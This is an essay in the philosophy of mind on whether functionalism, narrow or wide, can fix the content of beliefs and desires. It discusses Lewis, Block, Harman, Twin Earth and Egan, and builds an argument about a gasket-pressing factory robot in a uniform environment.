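# Functionalism, Factory Robots and Uniform Environments: When a Machine Can Be Said to Have Beliefs and Desires

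## What causal-role functionalism says about belief and desire

Causal-role functionalism is the view in the philosophy of mind that a state of a person, an animal or a machine is a belief, a desire or a pain because of its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other states, whatever material it occurs in. Some supporters count objects in the surroundings among those causes and effects, which raises the question of whether a simple robot could have beliefs by a standard that people fail. A robot on a production line might detect gaskets (the rings that seal a joint) and press them into place. The line hardly ever changes, so the robot's internal states almost always match what is on the belt. People's states match the world much less closely, because people encounter look-alikes, bad light and plans that go wrong.

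The usual first illustration of causal-role functionalism is pain. In a deliberately simple version from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004), pain is the state that bodily injury tends to cause and that tends to produce anxiety, the belief that something is wrong with the body, the desire to be out of that state and, unless a stronger desire interferes, wincing or moaning. On this version, something is in pain if and only if it has a state that plays this role. Very roughly, beliefs are states that arise from perception or inference, desires are states with the right ties to a creature's goals and needs, and the two combine to produce behaviour. Pettit (1998), in *Desire*, finds it striking that such an account identifies desire by its role alongside belief rather than by any particular feeling. That seems right for most desires, since someone can want to renew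 a passport without feeling any longing.

Functionalism developed in reaction to two other views, one of which was logical behaviourism. Logical behaviourists held that ascribing a mental state to someone only describes how that person would behave in given circumstances. Believing that it will rain, for example, might amount to a disposition to take an umbrella. But a woman who enjoys getting soaked may believe that it will rain and still leave her umbrella at home. How people act on a belief depends on what else they believe and want, so a behaviourist translation fails unless it mentions those other states. Ned Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, adds that functionalists take beliefs to be real causes, whereas the behaviourist Gilbert Ryle held that a disposition causes nothing and that brittleness, for example, is just the fact of breaking easily. Experimenters also treat beliefs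 as causes. They can vary whether a cigarette contains nicotine separately from whether the smoker believes that it does, and according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, the belief affects cravings more than the nicotine does.

The other rival, the identity theory, equates each type of mental state with a type of brain state. Functionalists found this too narrow because it seems to imply that no creature without a human-like brain could share human beliefs, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation.

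### Lewis's method

The account of belief mentions desire and the account of desire mentions belief, so a critic may suspect a circle. David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, showed how to avoid one by defining all the mental terms at once. He began with a detective who announces that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body. X was Body's partner in the gold fields, Y set a time bomb in the attic, X gave Z a lead pipe in the billiard room, and so on. The listeners have never heard these names before, but they can follow because the story defines them. X is whoever did the things that the story assigns to X, and likewise for Y and Z. If the listeners then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did these things, and that no other three people did, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

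Lewis proposed that mental terms work like the detective's letters. Take a toy theory with three sentences:

1. The light and sound of rain at a person's eyes and ears tend to cause the belief that it is raining.
2. Cold water on the skin tends to cause the desire to stay dry.
3. The belief that it is raining and the desire to stay dry together tend to make the arm reach for an umbrella.

Join the sentences into one, strike out the names of the two mental states, and put a variable in each gap:

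*There are states x₁ and x₂ such that the light and sound of rain at the eyes and ears tend to cause x₁, cold water on the skin tends to cause x₂, and x₁ and x₂ together tend to make the arm reach for an umbrella.*

Philosophers call this the Ramsey sentence of the theory, after Frank Ramsey, who devised the technique. Write T(x₁, x₂) for everything after "such that", and the definitions follow:

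- A person believes that it is raining if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that T(x₁, x₂), and the person is in x₁.
- A person desires to stay dry if and only if there are states x₁ and x₂ such that T(x₁, x₂), and the person is in x₂.

The definitions are no longer circular, because they contain words for stimuli, movements and causing but no mental words. The two states still depend on each other, since a creature with nothing in it to fill the place of x₂ would have no state that counts as x₁ either. This is why Lewis remarked that the mental terms stand or fall together.

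Three sentences are far too few, because a box with two switches and a mechanical arm could satisfy them. Lewis wanted to include every platitude about how stimuli, mental states and movements cause one another, provided that everyone knows it and knows that everyone else does. He required only that most of the platitudes be true, just as a detective's story is still about Y if it sends Y to the attic at 11:17 when Y really went at 11:37. The story that a prehistoric genius invented this theory is, Lewis said, a myth, but he hypothesized that mental words mean what they would mean if it were true. He admitted that he had not tested this hypothesis. His one piece of evidence was that the platitudes of common-sense psychology strike people as close to true by definition.

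### Roles and what fills them

Lewis's method separates the role, which the theory describes, from the filler, the state that plays that role. In people, the filler of the rain-belief role is presumably some pattern of activity in the brain. Lewis took the belief to be that filler, and he expected science to supply the premise needed to prove it. By definition, the belief is whatever fills the role. If physiology shows that a certain neural state fills the role, it follows that the belief is that neural state. This is the identity theorists' conclusion, but reached as a discovery about human beings, and Lewis allowed in a footnote that the filler might differ from one organism to another.

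Other functionalists identify the belief with the more abstract property of being in some state that fills the role. They want a human and a Martian with quite different insides to share literally the same belief, whereas on Lewis's view the two would share only the attribute of having it. Lewis's defenders can fairly reply that the neural state moves the arm, and it is hard to see what is left for the abstract property to cause. The dispute hardly matters to the question of who has beliefs, because on both views a creature has the belief exactly when something in it fills the role.

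The source of the role's description matters much more. Lewis took it from common sense. In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), Block used the name Psychofunctionalism for the view that takes it from scientific psychology instead. The role can then include things that reflection alone could not reveal, such as the decay of memory traces that a psychologist postulates to explain forgetting. Language agents are programs that use a language model to plan and act, and that store their goals and information as ordinary sentences. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), functionalism doesn't settle whether they have beliefs and desires until someone specifies the role. If the role comes from common sense, these programs seem to qualify more or less at once, because their designers made the stored sentences work as the platitudes require. A Psychofunctionalist may deny that they qualify, because their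 internal constitution differs so much from a human's.

No version builds a particular material into the role. Philosophers call the resulting possibility, that physically different states can fill the same role, multiple realizability. Block illustrates it with a machine that sells a Coke for ten cents and accepts five-cent and ten-cent coins. Its behaviour depends on which of two states it is in:

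| | State 1 | State 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five cents go in | Give nothing; go to State 2 | Give a Coke; go to State 1 |
| Ten cents go in | Give a Coke; stay in State 1 | Give a Coke and five cents change; go to State 1 |

One could call State 1 the desire for ten cents and State 2 the desire for five. Block adds that no functionalist would credit a Coke machine with desires, and that the functionalist claim concerns a far more complex table. Still, the example shows how little the table specifies about the states themselves. State 1 could be a raised lever or a charge in a circuit, as long as it leads to the right outputs and the right next state.

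Wooden and metal machines can both run the table, but Block notes that this alone does not refute the identity theory, since wood and metal can also share a temperature, which is a physical property. The functionalist argues that nobody can think of a physical property that belongs to all possible machines in State 1 and to nothing else. If the same is true of belief, a silicon machine is as much a candidate for having beliefs as any other system. *Against Coercion* (2026) applies the point to current AI, arguing that the difference between silicon and neurons cannot settle whether a system thinks, and that one has to examine the capacities its network realizes. It treats whether present models have aims and desires as a harder question that needs separate argument.

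### Block's dilemma

Block argued that functionalists face a problem whether they define the causal role loosely or strictly. If they define it loosely, the theory is what he calls liberal, meaning it implies that some things without minds have them. Suppose a description of a person identifies inputs and outputs only by number, and requires only that they stand in the right causal relations to the states in between. An economy could fit this description, since it also has inputs, outputs and internal states. In Block's thought experiment, a wealthy sheik gains control of Bolivia's finances and arranges them so that the flows of credit and debit, and if necessary the fifth time derivative of the balance of payments, relate to one another just as his own stimuli, mental states and movements do. By the loose standard, the economy of Bolivia now has the sheik's beliefs. Block thought that if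 anything is certain in this subject, it is that the economy of Bolivia could not have beliefs.

Defining causal roles strictly makes functionalism what Block calls chauvinist, meaning that it denies minds to things that have them. If inputs and outputs must be impulses in nerve cells, no machine can qualify. If outputs must be movements of arms and legs, an intelligent snake-like creature can't qualify either. Being strict about the inner workings also excludes things that have minds. Block imagines Martians who trade with humans, read their novels and go to their films. Psychologists from the two planets then discover that Martian minds run on different principles, perhaps with a few axioms and many rules of inference where human minds have many axioms and few rules. Block thinks it would be crude to conclude from this that the Martians had never wanted to see the films.

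Block doubted that there is a setting in between, because of the functionalists' own favourite argument, that the states which fill mental roles come in indefinitely many physical kinds. His example is someone so badly burned that she can communicate only through recordings of her brain activity, with an exciting thought for a dot and a dull thought for a dash. Her brain has become part of her output device. If states that fill mental roles can serve as outputs in this way, then outputs also come in indefinitely many physical kinds, and no physical description will fit the outputs of all minds and of nothing else. A separate description for each species would not help, since it would leave unexplained what the species have in common, and functionalists reject the same move when identity theorists make it.

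Block said that this shifts the burden of proof, but he did not call it a refutation. He also allowed that a future psychology of many kinds of creature might discover a role that fits them all, though he saw no way to tell in advance whether such a science is possible. The dilemma applies to the factory robot too. A condition for having beliefs that the robot can meet is open to the charge of liberalism, and a condition strict enough to exclude the robot may also exclude somebody who plainly has beliefs.

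Much of Block's essay concerns conscious experience, such as what a pain feels like. Whether something has beliefs and desires is a separate question, and Block treated it as one. He could conceive of how psychology might explain believing and desiring, but not of how it would explain the feel of a pain.

### Content, truth and satisfaction

Beliefs and desires represent things, and what they represent is called their content. If a woman thinks that the last bus has gone, her belief has the content that the last bus has gone. Philosophers usually take contents to be propositions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on belief gives the example of "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss", two sentences that express the same proposition.

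A belief's truth condition is how the world must be for the belief to be true. If a man believes that there is milk in the fridge, his belief is true if there is milk there, whatever he saw when he last looked. A desire instead has a satisfaction condition, which is how the world must be for the desire to be fulfilled. A child who wants snow tomorrow gets what she wants if it snows tomorrow, even though she can't make it snow. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* calls this a difference in direction of fit, meaning that a belief is supposed to fit the world, while the world is supposed to fit a desire. If there is no milk in the fridge, the man's belief is mistaken, but the child's desire isn't mistaken if it doesn't snow.

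Lewis's method accommodates the content of beliefs and desires. Because there are as many possible beliefs as there are propositions, no theory could list them one at a time, as the toy theory did. Lewis therefore suggested treating belief as a single relation between people and propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. The umbrella sentence then becomes one case of a general rule: a person who desires that p and believes that a certain action will make p true tends to perform that action, unless they have a stronger conflicting desire.

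The rule does not explain why a given state is a belief in one proposition and not in another. One proposal, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses as conceptual role semantics, is that the state's relations to other states determine the proposition. The belief that it is raining would be the state that leads to the belief that the streets are wet, and so on, in a network whose causal links mirror the logical and evidential links among propositions. This may not be enough, because a network could have all these links without any connection to actual rain. The toy theory has the same gap. It lost the words "that it is raining" along with the word "belief", and the role that remained begins with input to the eyes and ears, which may be the same whether the water on the window comes from a shower or a garden hose.

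## Narrow and wide functionalism: where the causal role begins and ends

A causal role that begins at the eyes and ears cannot determine whether a belief is about a garden hose or a shower if both can produce the same input. David Papineau (1993), in *Philosophical Naturalism*, treats this as a general problem for functionalism. He asks why the links of an internal causal chain should represent anything, given that nearly everything people think about lies outside their heads. For example, he believes that Lima is the capital of Peru, but he has never seen Lima, and it is not obvious how an arrangement of neurons can be about a distant city.

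Papineau argues that functionalists don't answer this question just by mentioning rain in the phrase "the belief that it is raining", because the words after "that" could merely label an internal role. Lewis's comparison with temperature helps to show why. The number 20 picks out a temperature, and people can use it to predict how a room will feel, but a room at 20 degrees is not about the number 20.

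Papineau makes the point with possible worlds, or complete ways things might be, which some philosophers use to model contents. The desire for a cool room corresponds to the set of worlds in which the room is cool, and the belief that opening the window will cool it corresponds to the set in which opening the window does cool it. A functionalist can use the relation between these sets to predict whether someone will open the window. Whether the belief is true and the desire satisfied depends on whether the actual world belongs to these sets, but the prediction doesn't use that information. Any other system of labels would work just as well for prediction if it linked the same states to the same movements.

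The problem is sharpest for narrow functionalism, whose causal roles begin at the sense organs or sensors and end at bodily or mechanical movements.

### Lengthening the role

The natural remedy is to lengthen the role at both ends. Wide functionalism does this by including objects and events in the surroundings. On the input side the role then takes in distal causes, such as the rain itself and not only the sound at the ear. On the output side it takes in distal effects, such as staying dry and not only the movement of the arm. Papineau describes the most direct version of this remedy, although he rejects it. With the word "regularly" added, to keep out one-off accidents, it comes to two clauses:

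- A belief has the truth condition that *p* if and only if the circumstance that *p*, out in the world, is what regularly causes the belief.
- A desire has the satisfaction condition that *q* if and only if *q*, out in the world, is what the desire regularly brings about.

This is the simple wide account. It leaves the middle of the causal role unchanged, so beliefs and desires must still combine to produce movement. The two added clauses specify what the states represent.

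The factory robot fits the clauses well. Light from a gasket reaches its camera, and the camera's reading puts the controller into a certain state. The regular distal cause of that state is a gasket on the belt, so its truth condition is that there is a gasket on the belt. A second state, present whenever the robot is working, combines with the first to move the arm. The regular result is that a gasket sits in its place, so that is what the robot wants.

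The clauses fit many human beliefs less well. Tomorrow's snow does not cause today's belief that it will snow tomorrow, and most people who believe something about Lima got that belief from a book or a teacher. A defender would have to start with beliefs that come directly from perception and explain other beliefs by their connections to these. This limitation doesn't count against the robot, since all its information is about what is in front of its camera.

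Papineau rejects the account for a different reason. A plastic ice-cream or a hologram can also cause the belief that there is an ice-cream on the table. This leads to the disjunction problem, in which a state with several possible causes seems to represent "this or that or the other" and so can never be mistaken. He concludes that a theory needs a way to pick out the right cause, and he looks for one in selected functions, the effects for which evolution or learning kept a state.

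### Regular causes or normal functioning

Five years before Papineau's book, Gilbert Harman (1988), in *Wide Functionalism*, defended a wide view that differs importantly from the simple account. Harman modelled psychology on biology. A heart is an organ that pumps blood, whatever its shape or material. Similarly, he held that the function of beliefs is to record information about the world and the function of desires is to specify goals. He called an explanation wide if it appeals to an actual or possible environment, and he thought few psychological explanations, if any, are narrow.

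In Harman's account, the wide view is older. Behaviourists usually used "stimulus" to mean something in a creature's surroundings that it could perceive. Wilfrid Sellars added inner states but still included the surroundings. He distinguished transitions into the system, as when someone sees a red thing and thinks "That's red", from inferences within it and from transitions out of it into action. The narrow versions came from W. V. Quine, who identified a stimulus with a pattern of stimulation at the nerves, and from Hilary Putnam, who in the 1960s compared minds to machines with sensory inputs and motor outputs, though he soon gave this up.

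One of Harman's arguments uses a small program with three possible input states, A, B and C. A leads to output X, C leads to output Y, and B has no effect. Nobody could tell from this description that the system is an air-conditioner with a thermostat. A normally results from a temperature above 72 degrees Fahrenheit, B from one between 68 and 72, and C from one below 68, while X turns the cooling on and Y turns it off. Harman grants that the narrow description is correct, and objects only that it doesn't help anyone understand how the system functions.

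Harman's word "normally" matters, as his example of a radio receiver shows. Some of the currents in a radio carry the signal, some are harmless leaks, and some are short circuits. An engineer can sort them only by knowing that the receiver is meant to pick up broadcasts and turn them into sound. Harman thinks the same is true of minds. A hallucination is a kind of misfunction, and a theory that mentions only internal states cannot class it as one. He concludes that narrow functionalism isn't really functionalism, because it cannot identify the functions.

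In a companion essay he discusses a radar aimer, a device that calculates where enemy planes will be and points the guns. It still represents planes when the guns miss. It represents them even when it sits on a laboratory bench with no radar or guns attached, because the engineers who test it have its normal operation in mind. What it represents doesn't depend on how often it succeeds. The same is true of an animal's concept of food. An animal that tries to eat something inedible is making a mistake, because the concept has its function in relation to real food.

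Harman holds that a concept's content depends on how the concept works when nothing goes wrong, whereas on the simple wide account it depends on what regularly happens. An argument based on how often people's states have unusual causes would threaten the simple account but might not affect Harman's.

For this protection, Harman needs an account of what is normal. For a radar aimer, the designers' plans can supply one. For people, he offers no general account. He says that content is often relative to a choice of normal context, and compares this with solubility, since whether a substance counts as soluble in water depends on the temperature, pressure and other conditions taken as standard. If "normal" only meant "usual", his view would be the same as the simple wide account. His examples show that he means more than that, but if he means how a state is supposed to work, something has to determine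 this.

Harman also describes Jonathan Bennett's gradual account of belief, proposed in 1976. Bennett began with systems that have a goal, meaning that they do what they can to achieve it. Such a system registers that an action is needed if it has a state that arises because the action is needed and that leads the system to take it. Bennett then allowed for abnormal causes, which produce mistakes, and for several goals at once. He held that these complications make a system's states progressively more like beliefs and desires. By this standard the factory robot arguably registers that a gasket needs pressing, but because it has a single goal and a fixed routine, its states are only slightly like beliefs and desires.

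### Twin Earth

The best-known argument that surroundings affect content is a thought experiment that Putnam published in 1975. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which looks and tastes like water, has a different chemical formula, abbreviated as XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart. Everyone on Earth has a duplicate on Twin Earth who responds to the same stimuli with the same movements and draws the same inferences. Even so, Putnam argued, the word "water" refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

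The same seems to hold for beliefs. A thirsty man on Earth believes that there is water in his glass, while his duplicate has a matching belief about XYZ. Philosophers call the contents of such beliefs broad, because they depend partly on the believer's surroundings. In *Content and Context*, Lynne Rudder Baker (1994) concludes that beliefs are relational states, since a person's intrinsic properties are not enough to give her the belief that water is wet.

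In *Functionalism and Broad Content*, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit (1988) asked what broad contents imply for functionalism. They are a problem for narrow functionalism because the man and his duplicate have states with exactly the same narrow roles, so those roles can't make their beliefs differ. A wide functionalist can point out that one man's state is linked to H₂O and the other's to XYZ. Harman took the wide view because he thought psychological explanation needed it anyway, and he discussed Twin Earth mainly to answer people who thought it supported the narrow view.

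Putnam's case can be adapted to factory robots, without the strange chemistry. Suppose two identical robots leave the same workshop, one for the gasket line and the other for a sweet factory, where it handles liquorice rings that look just like gaskets through its camera. On the simple wide account, the same internal state represents a gasket in one robot and a liquorice ring in the other. Some people will find this less convincing than Putnam's case, and will say that both robots represent nothing more specific than a dark ring.

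Travel between the planets is a problem for wide views. Suppose that a woman from Earth lands on an ocean of XYZ and comes to believe that there is water all around her. Putnam's view implies that her belief is false, and Harman agrees. But XYZ caused the belief, so a wide account based only on present causes would imply that it is true. Harman answers that the normal context for her thoughts is still Earth. If she stays long enough, Twin Earth becomes the normal context and her thoughts come to be about XYZ, although he admits that any date for the change would be somewhat arbitrary. Conceding that a long stay can change what is normal makes his view less secure than the radar aimer example suggested, because it means that what usually happens affects content on his view too.

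Some philosophers, including William Lycan, draw the opposite lesson from duplicates. Since a person and all his duplicates would respond identically to the same input, they infer that only the narrow states explain the response. Harman compares this to an inquest. Charles pushes Bob out of a boat, and Bob drowns. Bob would have drowned no matter who pushed him, but the inquest still needs to establish that it was Charles. The comparison shows that a good explanation can include more than the minimum needed to produce the result, but not that the minimal explanation is wrong. Harman himself allows that one can arrive at a notion of narrow belief by abstracting from the wide one.

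### Long arms and short arms

Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, called Harman's roles "long-armed" because they extend to things in the world, and contrasted them with "short-armed" roles, which stop roughly at the skin. Block preferred short-armed roles. He agreed that part of meaning concerns the world, but he explained that part with a separate theory of reference, so his account has two factors where Harman's has one.

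Block suspects that Harman is bringing in a theory of reference piece by piece. Harman adds a normal context for the traveller on Twin Earth, and for someone who can't tell an elm from a beech, he adds the role that "elm" plays in the minds of experts who can. Block then asks about a person who misunderstood an overheard conversation about Aristotle and now believes mostly false things about him. For this person's thoughts to be about Aristotle, the role might have to include a chain of speakers going back to the ancient world. Block proposes cutting off everything outside the skin, which leaves his own short-armed role. If the part cut off is just a familiar theory of reference, his disagreement with Harman is merely verbal.

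Harman denies that there is a natural boundary between the inner and outer parts of a concept's causal role. The boundary might be at the skin, the nerve endings, the brain or some central region of the brain, and he sees no reason to favour any of these. He adds that, for most concepts, nobody can describe the inner role without mentioning how the concept functions in relation to the world.

This disagreement makes little difference to the factory robot's case. Block's second factor still has to explain how a state comes to refer to things outside. One candidate he mentions is an indicator theory, which models reference on the way a thermometer indicates temperature, though he thought such theories had serious problems. If the second factor were an indicator theory, the robot could satisfy it as easily as it satisfies the simple wide account, because its state indicates gaskets very reliably.

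By 1986 Block had also softened his earlier attack on functionalism. He was willing to settle for a theory of human meaning alone, even though this made the theory chauvinist. He thought his charge of liberalism had been strongest against functionalist theories of experience, and that a functionalist theory might be acceptable for states such as beliefs.

### Egan's defence of narrow states

Frances Egan's *In Defence of Narrow Mindedness* (1999) supports the narrow side but accepts much of what Putnam and Harman said about content. Egan argues that psychology should classify internal states without reference to the surroundings, and that those states may still have wide contents. Her model is computational psychology, which describes a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes.

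Egan adapts an example from Martin Davies. A component of one creature's visual system, the visex, computes depth from the difference between the images in the two eyes. Another creature's auditory system contains a physically identical component, the audex, which computes some property of sounds. If a surgeon swapped them, neither creature's behaviour nor the workings of its head would change. Egan concludes that the visex and the audex are the same computational mechanism, although the visex's states represent depth and the audex's represent features of sound. She thinks there is probably a real case, since David Marr's theory of vision includes an early filter that computes a curve-smoothing function, and each of the senses is likely to have a device that does the same.

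Egan's main argument is that narrow classification gives more general theories. If explorers found creatures on a distant planet who behaved just as humans do, scientists would want to know what the two species had in common inside, despite their different histories and surroundings. A theory that built those differences into its categories would miss what they shared. Egan adds that science since Galileo has explained complex behaviour by separating the contributing factors, and that with a narrow theory, psychologists must specify the contribution of the surroundings separately. She claims only that narrow categories are preferable, other things being equal.

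Christopher Peacocke objected that purely formal theories leave out what psychology most needs to explain, such as how someone comes to see that a cup is within reach. A theory about mathematical functions doesn't mention cups or distances. Egan replies that psychologists supplement the formal theory with an interpretation, which pairs the internal states with visible features of the creature's normal surroundings. Without the interpretation, nobody could recognise the computation as vision. The device would compute the same function anywhere, but this would enable the creature to see only in some surroundings.

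This reply mostly supports the wide functionalist. A state counts as the belief that there is a gasket on the belt because of its content, and Egan accepts that such contents usually depend on the surroundings. Her narrow states are therefore not enough for that belief. She may well be right that psychology explains more when it classifies states narrowly, but that would not show that narrow functionalism explains what it is to believe something in particular.

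Egan's reading of Marr also raises a difficulty for the simple wide account. Marr took a state to represent a feature of the world when he could find a suitable correlation, as he did for depth and surface orientation. The structures he called edges can correlate with a change in orientation, depth, lighting or reflectance, and he took them to represent that whole range of alternatives. Zero-crossings correlate with nothing so easily described, since some match features of the scene and others are by-products of the imaging process. Marr took them to represent only discontinuities in the image, and did not look for their distal causes.

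Egan infers from this that psychologists assign whatever content helps to explain the ability they are studying, and that Marr's practice doesn't support causal theories of content. If so, there may be no single answer to whether the factory robot's state represents a gasket, a dark ring or a pattern on the camera. A manager who wants to know how the robot assembles joints and an engineer who is testing the camera could have good reasons to give different answers. This will be hard to accept for anyone who thinks that what a creature believes is a fact about the creature, regardless of who describes it.

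### Content, surroundings and location

These debates mix three questions: how a state gets any content, whether its content depends on the surroundings, and whether the mind extends beyond the head. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes using functionalism to explain why mental states represent anything at all from using it to explain why a state has a particular content, such as "tree". Twin Earth concerns particular contents, because it starts with two people who obviously have beliefs, and the question is whether those beliefs differ.

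John McDowell suggested that the puzzle about how states get content arises only for those who think of beliefs as things inside the head. Papineau thinks this is backwards. Depending on things outside a person is not enough to give a state content, since being solvent, popular or married also depends on such things and none of these states represents anything. Accepting everything Putnam said about water therefore gives us no reason to think that the factory robot has beliefs. The simple wide account is more ambitious, because its clauses are supposed to explain how a state comes to represent something.

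Where the mind is located is a separate question. A banknote is genuine because a central bank issued it, but it can still be in someone's wallet. Similarly, Egan points out that philosophers who classify mental states by their surroundings do not usually deny that the states are in the head. In 1998, Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further and argued that parts of the surroundings can be part of a mind. A wide functionalist can reject their view and still hold that a gasket on the belt helps determine what the state in the robot's controller represents.

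## The factory robot argument

On the gasket line, a feeder drops rubber rings one at a time onto a pale belt, which carries them under a camera. When the camera detects a dark ring, a memory cell in the robot's controller switches on (state G). The foreman switches on a second cell (state P) at the start of each shift, and it stays on until the shift ends. While G and P are both on, an arm picks up the ring and presses it into a groove in a pump housing, and G switches off. If P is off, the ring rides past and falls into a bin. G is the candidate for a belief and P for a desire. As with people's beliefs and desires, neither produces movement without the other.

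Very little goes wrong in this factory. The lamps never fail, the feeder contains only gaskets, and a fresh housing is always ready in its clamp. G and P therefore meet the two clauses of the simple wide account, so on that account the robot believes there is a gasket on the belt and wants a gasket in the groove.

The robot is invented, but philosophers have discussed similar machines. In *Explanation in Biopsychology*, Ruth Millikan describes a washing machine that fails to fill because someone put the soap in the tub and the rising suds tripped the water cut-off. She remarks that it would be natural to say the washer thought it was full. Owners sometimes misuse washing machines, but nobody interferes with the robot, and G is hardly ever on when no gasket is present.

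### From the robot to people

The comparison with people gives an argument against the simple wide account:

1. On the simple wide account, regular distal causes fix what a belief represents, and regular distal effects fix what a desire is for.
2. In the factory, G has one such cause and P has one such effect, so the robot has a belief and a desire.
3. Human beliefs have many distal causes and human desires have many distal effects, so people do not qualify.
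4. People have beliefs and desires if anything does.
5. So the simple wide account is wrong or incomplete.

Because premise 4 is conditional, it is hard to escape the argument by doubting that beliefs exist. If nothing has beliefs, the account is wrong about the robot, and if anything does, then people do, so the account is wrong about people.

Someone who accepts that the robot has beliefs can still object that the account leaves people out. Without the robot, a defender could say that the account describes an ideal that real creatures only approach, just as no line on paper is perfectly straight. But the robot meets the standard, even though it is a very unpromising candidate for a mind. In Block's terms, the account looks both liberal about robots and chauvinist about people.

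### Too many causes and too many effects

The argument for premise 3 rests on the disjunction problem, which Papineau illustrated with fake ice-creams. Suppose a child sees a plastic cone in a shop window and believes there is an ice-cream in front of her. Plastic cones are among the causes of such beliefs, so the account seems to imply that her belief is true.

This is a serious problem because beliefs must be capable of being false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* says that any theory of content must allow for false beliefs, inaccurate memories and unsatisfied desires. The nineteenth-century philosopher Franz Brentano thought that the mental differed from everything else in its capacity to be related to something that doesn't exist, as a false belief is related to a fact that doesn't obtain. Millikan, in *Naturalizing Intentionality*,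 disagrees, because any purpose can go unfulfilled. A stomach may fail to digest food, and a blink may fail to keep out sand, although neither is about anything. If she is right, the capacity to fail isn't enough to make a state a belief, but it may still be necessary.

Papineau finds the same problem with desires. If the child buys a real ice-cream, she gets something cold and sweet, but she may also get sticky fingers and lose her appetite for dinner. The account seems to imply that she wanted any one of these results, so that sticky fingers alone would have satisfied her.

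This gives people the wrong beliefs and desires rather than none, so premise 3 is better put as the claim that people do not qualify for the beliefs and desires they actually have. One could also read the account as requiring a single regular cause, but then the child's belief has no truth condition at all, which is also unacceptable.

### What "regularly" and "typically" can do

A defender will reply that premise 3 is too strong. The account refers to regular causes, and ice-cream causes most beliefs about ice-cream. Functionalists seldom claim more. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes pain as a state that injury *tends* to cause. A few odd cases involving plastic cones shouldn't count against a theory of belief if similar exceptions don't count against a theory of pain.

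This reply works for many everyday beliefs, but how far it extends depends on what "tends" means. If it refers to frequency, a belief is about whatever causes it most often. But some beliefs are usually false. Suppose the child's street has a toy shop with a convincing plastic cone in the window and nowhere that sells ice-cream. The plastic cone may then cause most of her beliefs that there is an ice-cream in front of her, and on the frequency reading these are true beliefs about plastic.

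Papineau discusses the less fanciful possibility that natural selection has given people a tendency to believe, before a fight they cannot avoid, that they won't be injured, even when they probably will be. The approach of a dangerous fight regularly causes this belief, but nobody would conclude that the belief is true whenever one is approaching. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* lists reliable misrepresentations of this general kind among the standard objections to causal theories.

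Frequency gives even stranger results for desires. According to Millikan, predators' mechanisms for getting food typically fail many times for every success. The most frequent result of a predator's desire for prey is therefore a failed chase, which isn't what the predator wants.

Alternatively, "tends" could describe a disposition. If someone puts an ice-cream in front of the child in good light, she will believe that it is there, however rarely this happens. This seems true even of the child in the street with the toy shop. But she has the same disposition towards good plastic cones, so the problem of fakes returns. The defender needs a reason to count only the first disposition, and neither frequencies nor dispositions provide one.

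Premise 3 is weaker for desires than it first appears, for a different reason. A desire can produce many different movements and still lead quite reliably to the same result. In *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, Millikan points out that people get to New York by different motorways, by train or by bus, and that they get what they want from others by charm, an air of authority, threats or tears. Only the result matters on the simple wide account, and a great many ordinary desires, such as the desire to get to New York, usually end in the result that the person wanted. Premise 3 is right about hunting and ambition, and about the side effects that come with almost any success, but the variety of routes to New York does not support it.

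### Whether the robot's states have one cause

Premise 2 also needs a closer look, because the account gives no reason to say that G represents the gasket on the belt rather than its earlier drop from the feeder. Every gasket on the belt has just fallen from the feeder, and before that a lorry brought it from a supplier. As long as nothing goes wrong, G follows the drop just as regularly as it follows the gasket's arrival under the camera. The same problem arises for P, which regularly leads to a gasket in a groove, a pump that doesn't leak and, some weeks later, a dry floor for the customer.

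The uniform factory removes rival causes such as plastic cones, but it makes this other ambiguity worse, because each link of the chain always occurs with the next. People have some advantage because the links sometimes occur separately for them. A child sometimes sees an ice-cream that didn't come from the freezer, and sometimes sees the freezer open when there is no ice-cream, so her belief correlates more closely with the ice-cream than with the freezer opening.

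Certain aquatic bacteria are a living example. They contain a chain of about twenty magnetic particles that works as a compass needle. Buller explains in *Individualism and Evolutionary Psychology* that, in the Northern Hemisphere, following the needle to geomagnetic north also takes these bacteria down towards the oxygen-free water they need. Fred Dretske thought it indeterminate whether the chain indicates oxygen-free water, geomagnetic north or merely magnetic north. Millikan held that it represents only the direction of oxygen-free water, since nothing else benefits the bacterium. While the three directions coincide, as they normally do, regularity alone cannot settle the dispute. They differ if someone holds a bar magnet overhead, or moves the bacterium to the Southern Hemisphere, where it swims upwards and dies.

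So premise 2 is true only if something other than regularity singles out the gasket from the rest of the chain. But if premise 2 is false, that doesn't help the account's defenders, because the account then doesn't give the robot a definite belief.

Another reply to premise 2 is that two memory cells are far too few. Lewis defined mental states by their places in a whole network, and G is connected only to the arm. Similarly, Millikan says that the washing machine's water switch adjusts the machine to a condition in the world, as do the mechanisms by which an animal detects the approach of winter, but that explicit human beliefs adjust people to conditions by taking part in inference. She pictures beliefs as a model of the surroundings and desires as a model of the creature's goals. Practical thinking then consists of tinkering with these models until they show a way from the present situation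 to the desired one, which the robot cannot do because it has no such models.

A functionalist can reasonably require a network and so deny that the robot has beliefs. But if the account excludes people because their beliefs have too many causes, adding another requirement won't include them. The network would help only if it determined what each belief represents, and then distal causes would no longer have the role that premise 1 gives them.

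### Laws, norms and capacities

Premise 1 states the simple wide account, so defenders of that account can hardly deny it. They can still ask why anyone would want regularities to fix content. One motive is the idea that a science of the mind must consist of laws. If laws connected beliefs with things in the world, it would be natural to use those laws to determine what the beliefs are about.

Millikan thinks there are no such laws, at least for human beings. A behaviour succeeds only if the surroundings are suitable, and an animal can keep its blood at the right temperature much more easily than it can keep its prey within reach. She says this has been obvious to everyone, but theorists who wanted laws concluded that a scientific psychology would have to be narrow and ignore the surroundings, while she gives up the laws.

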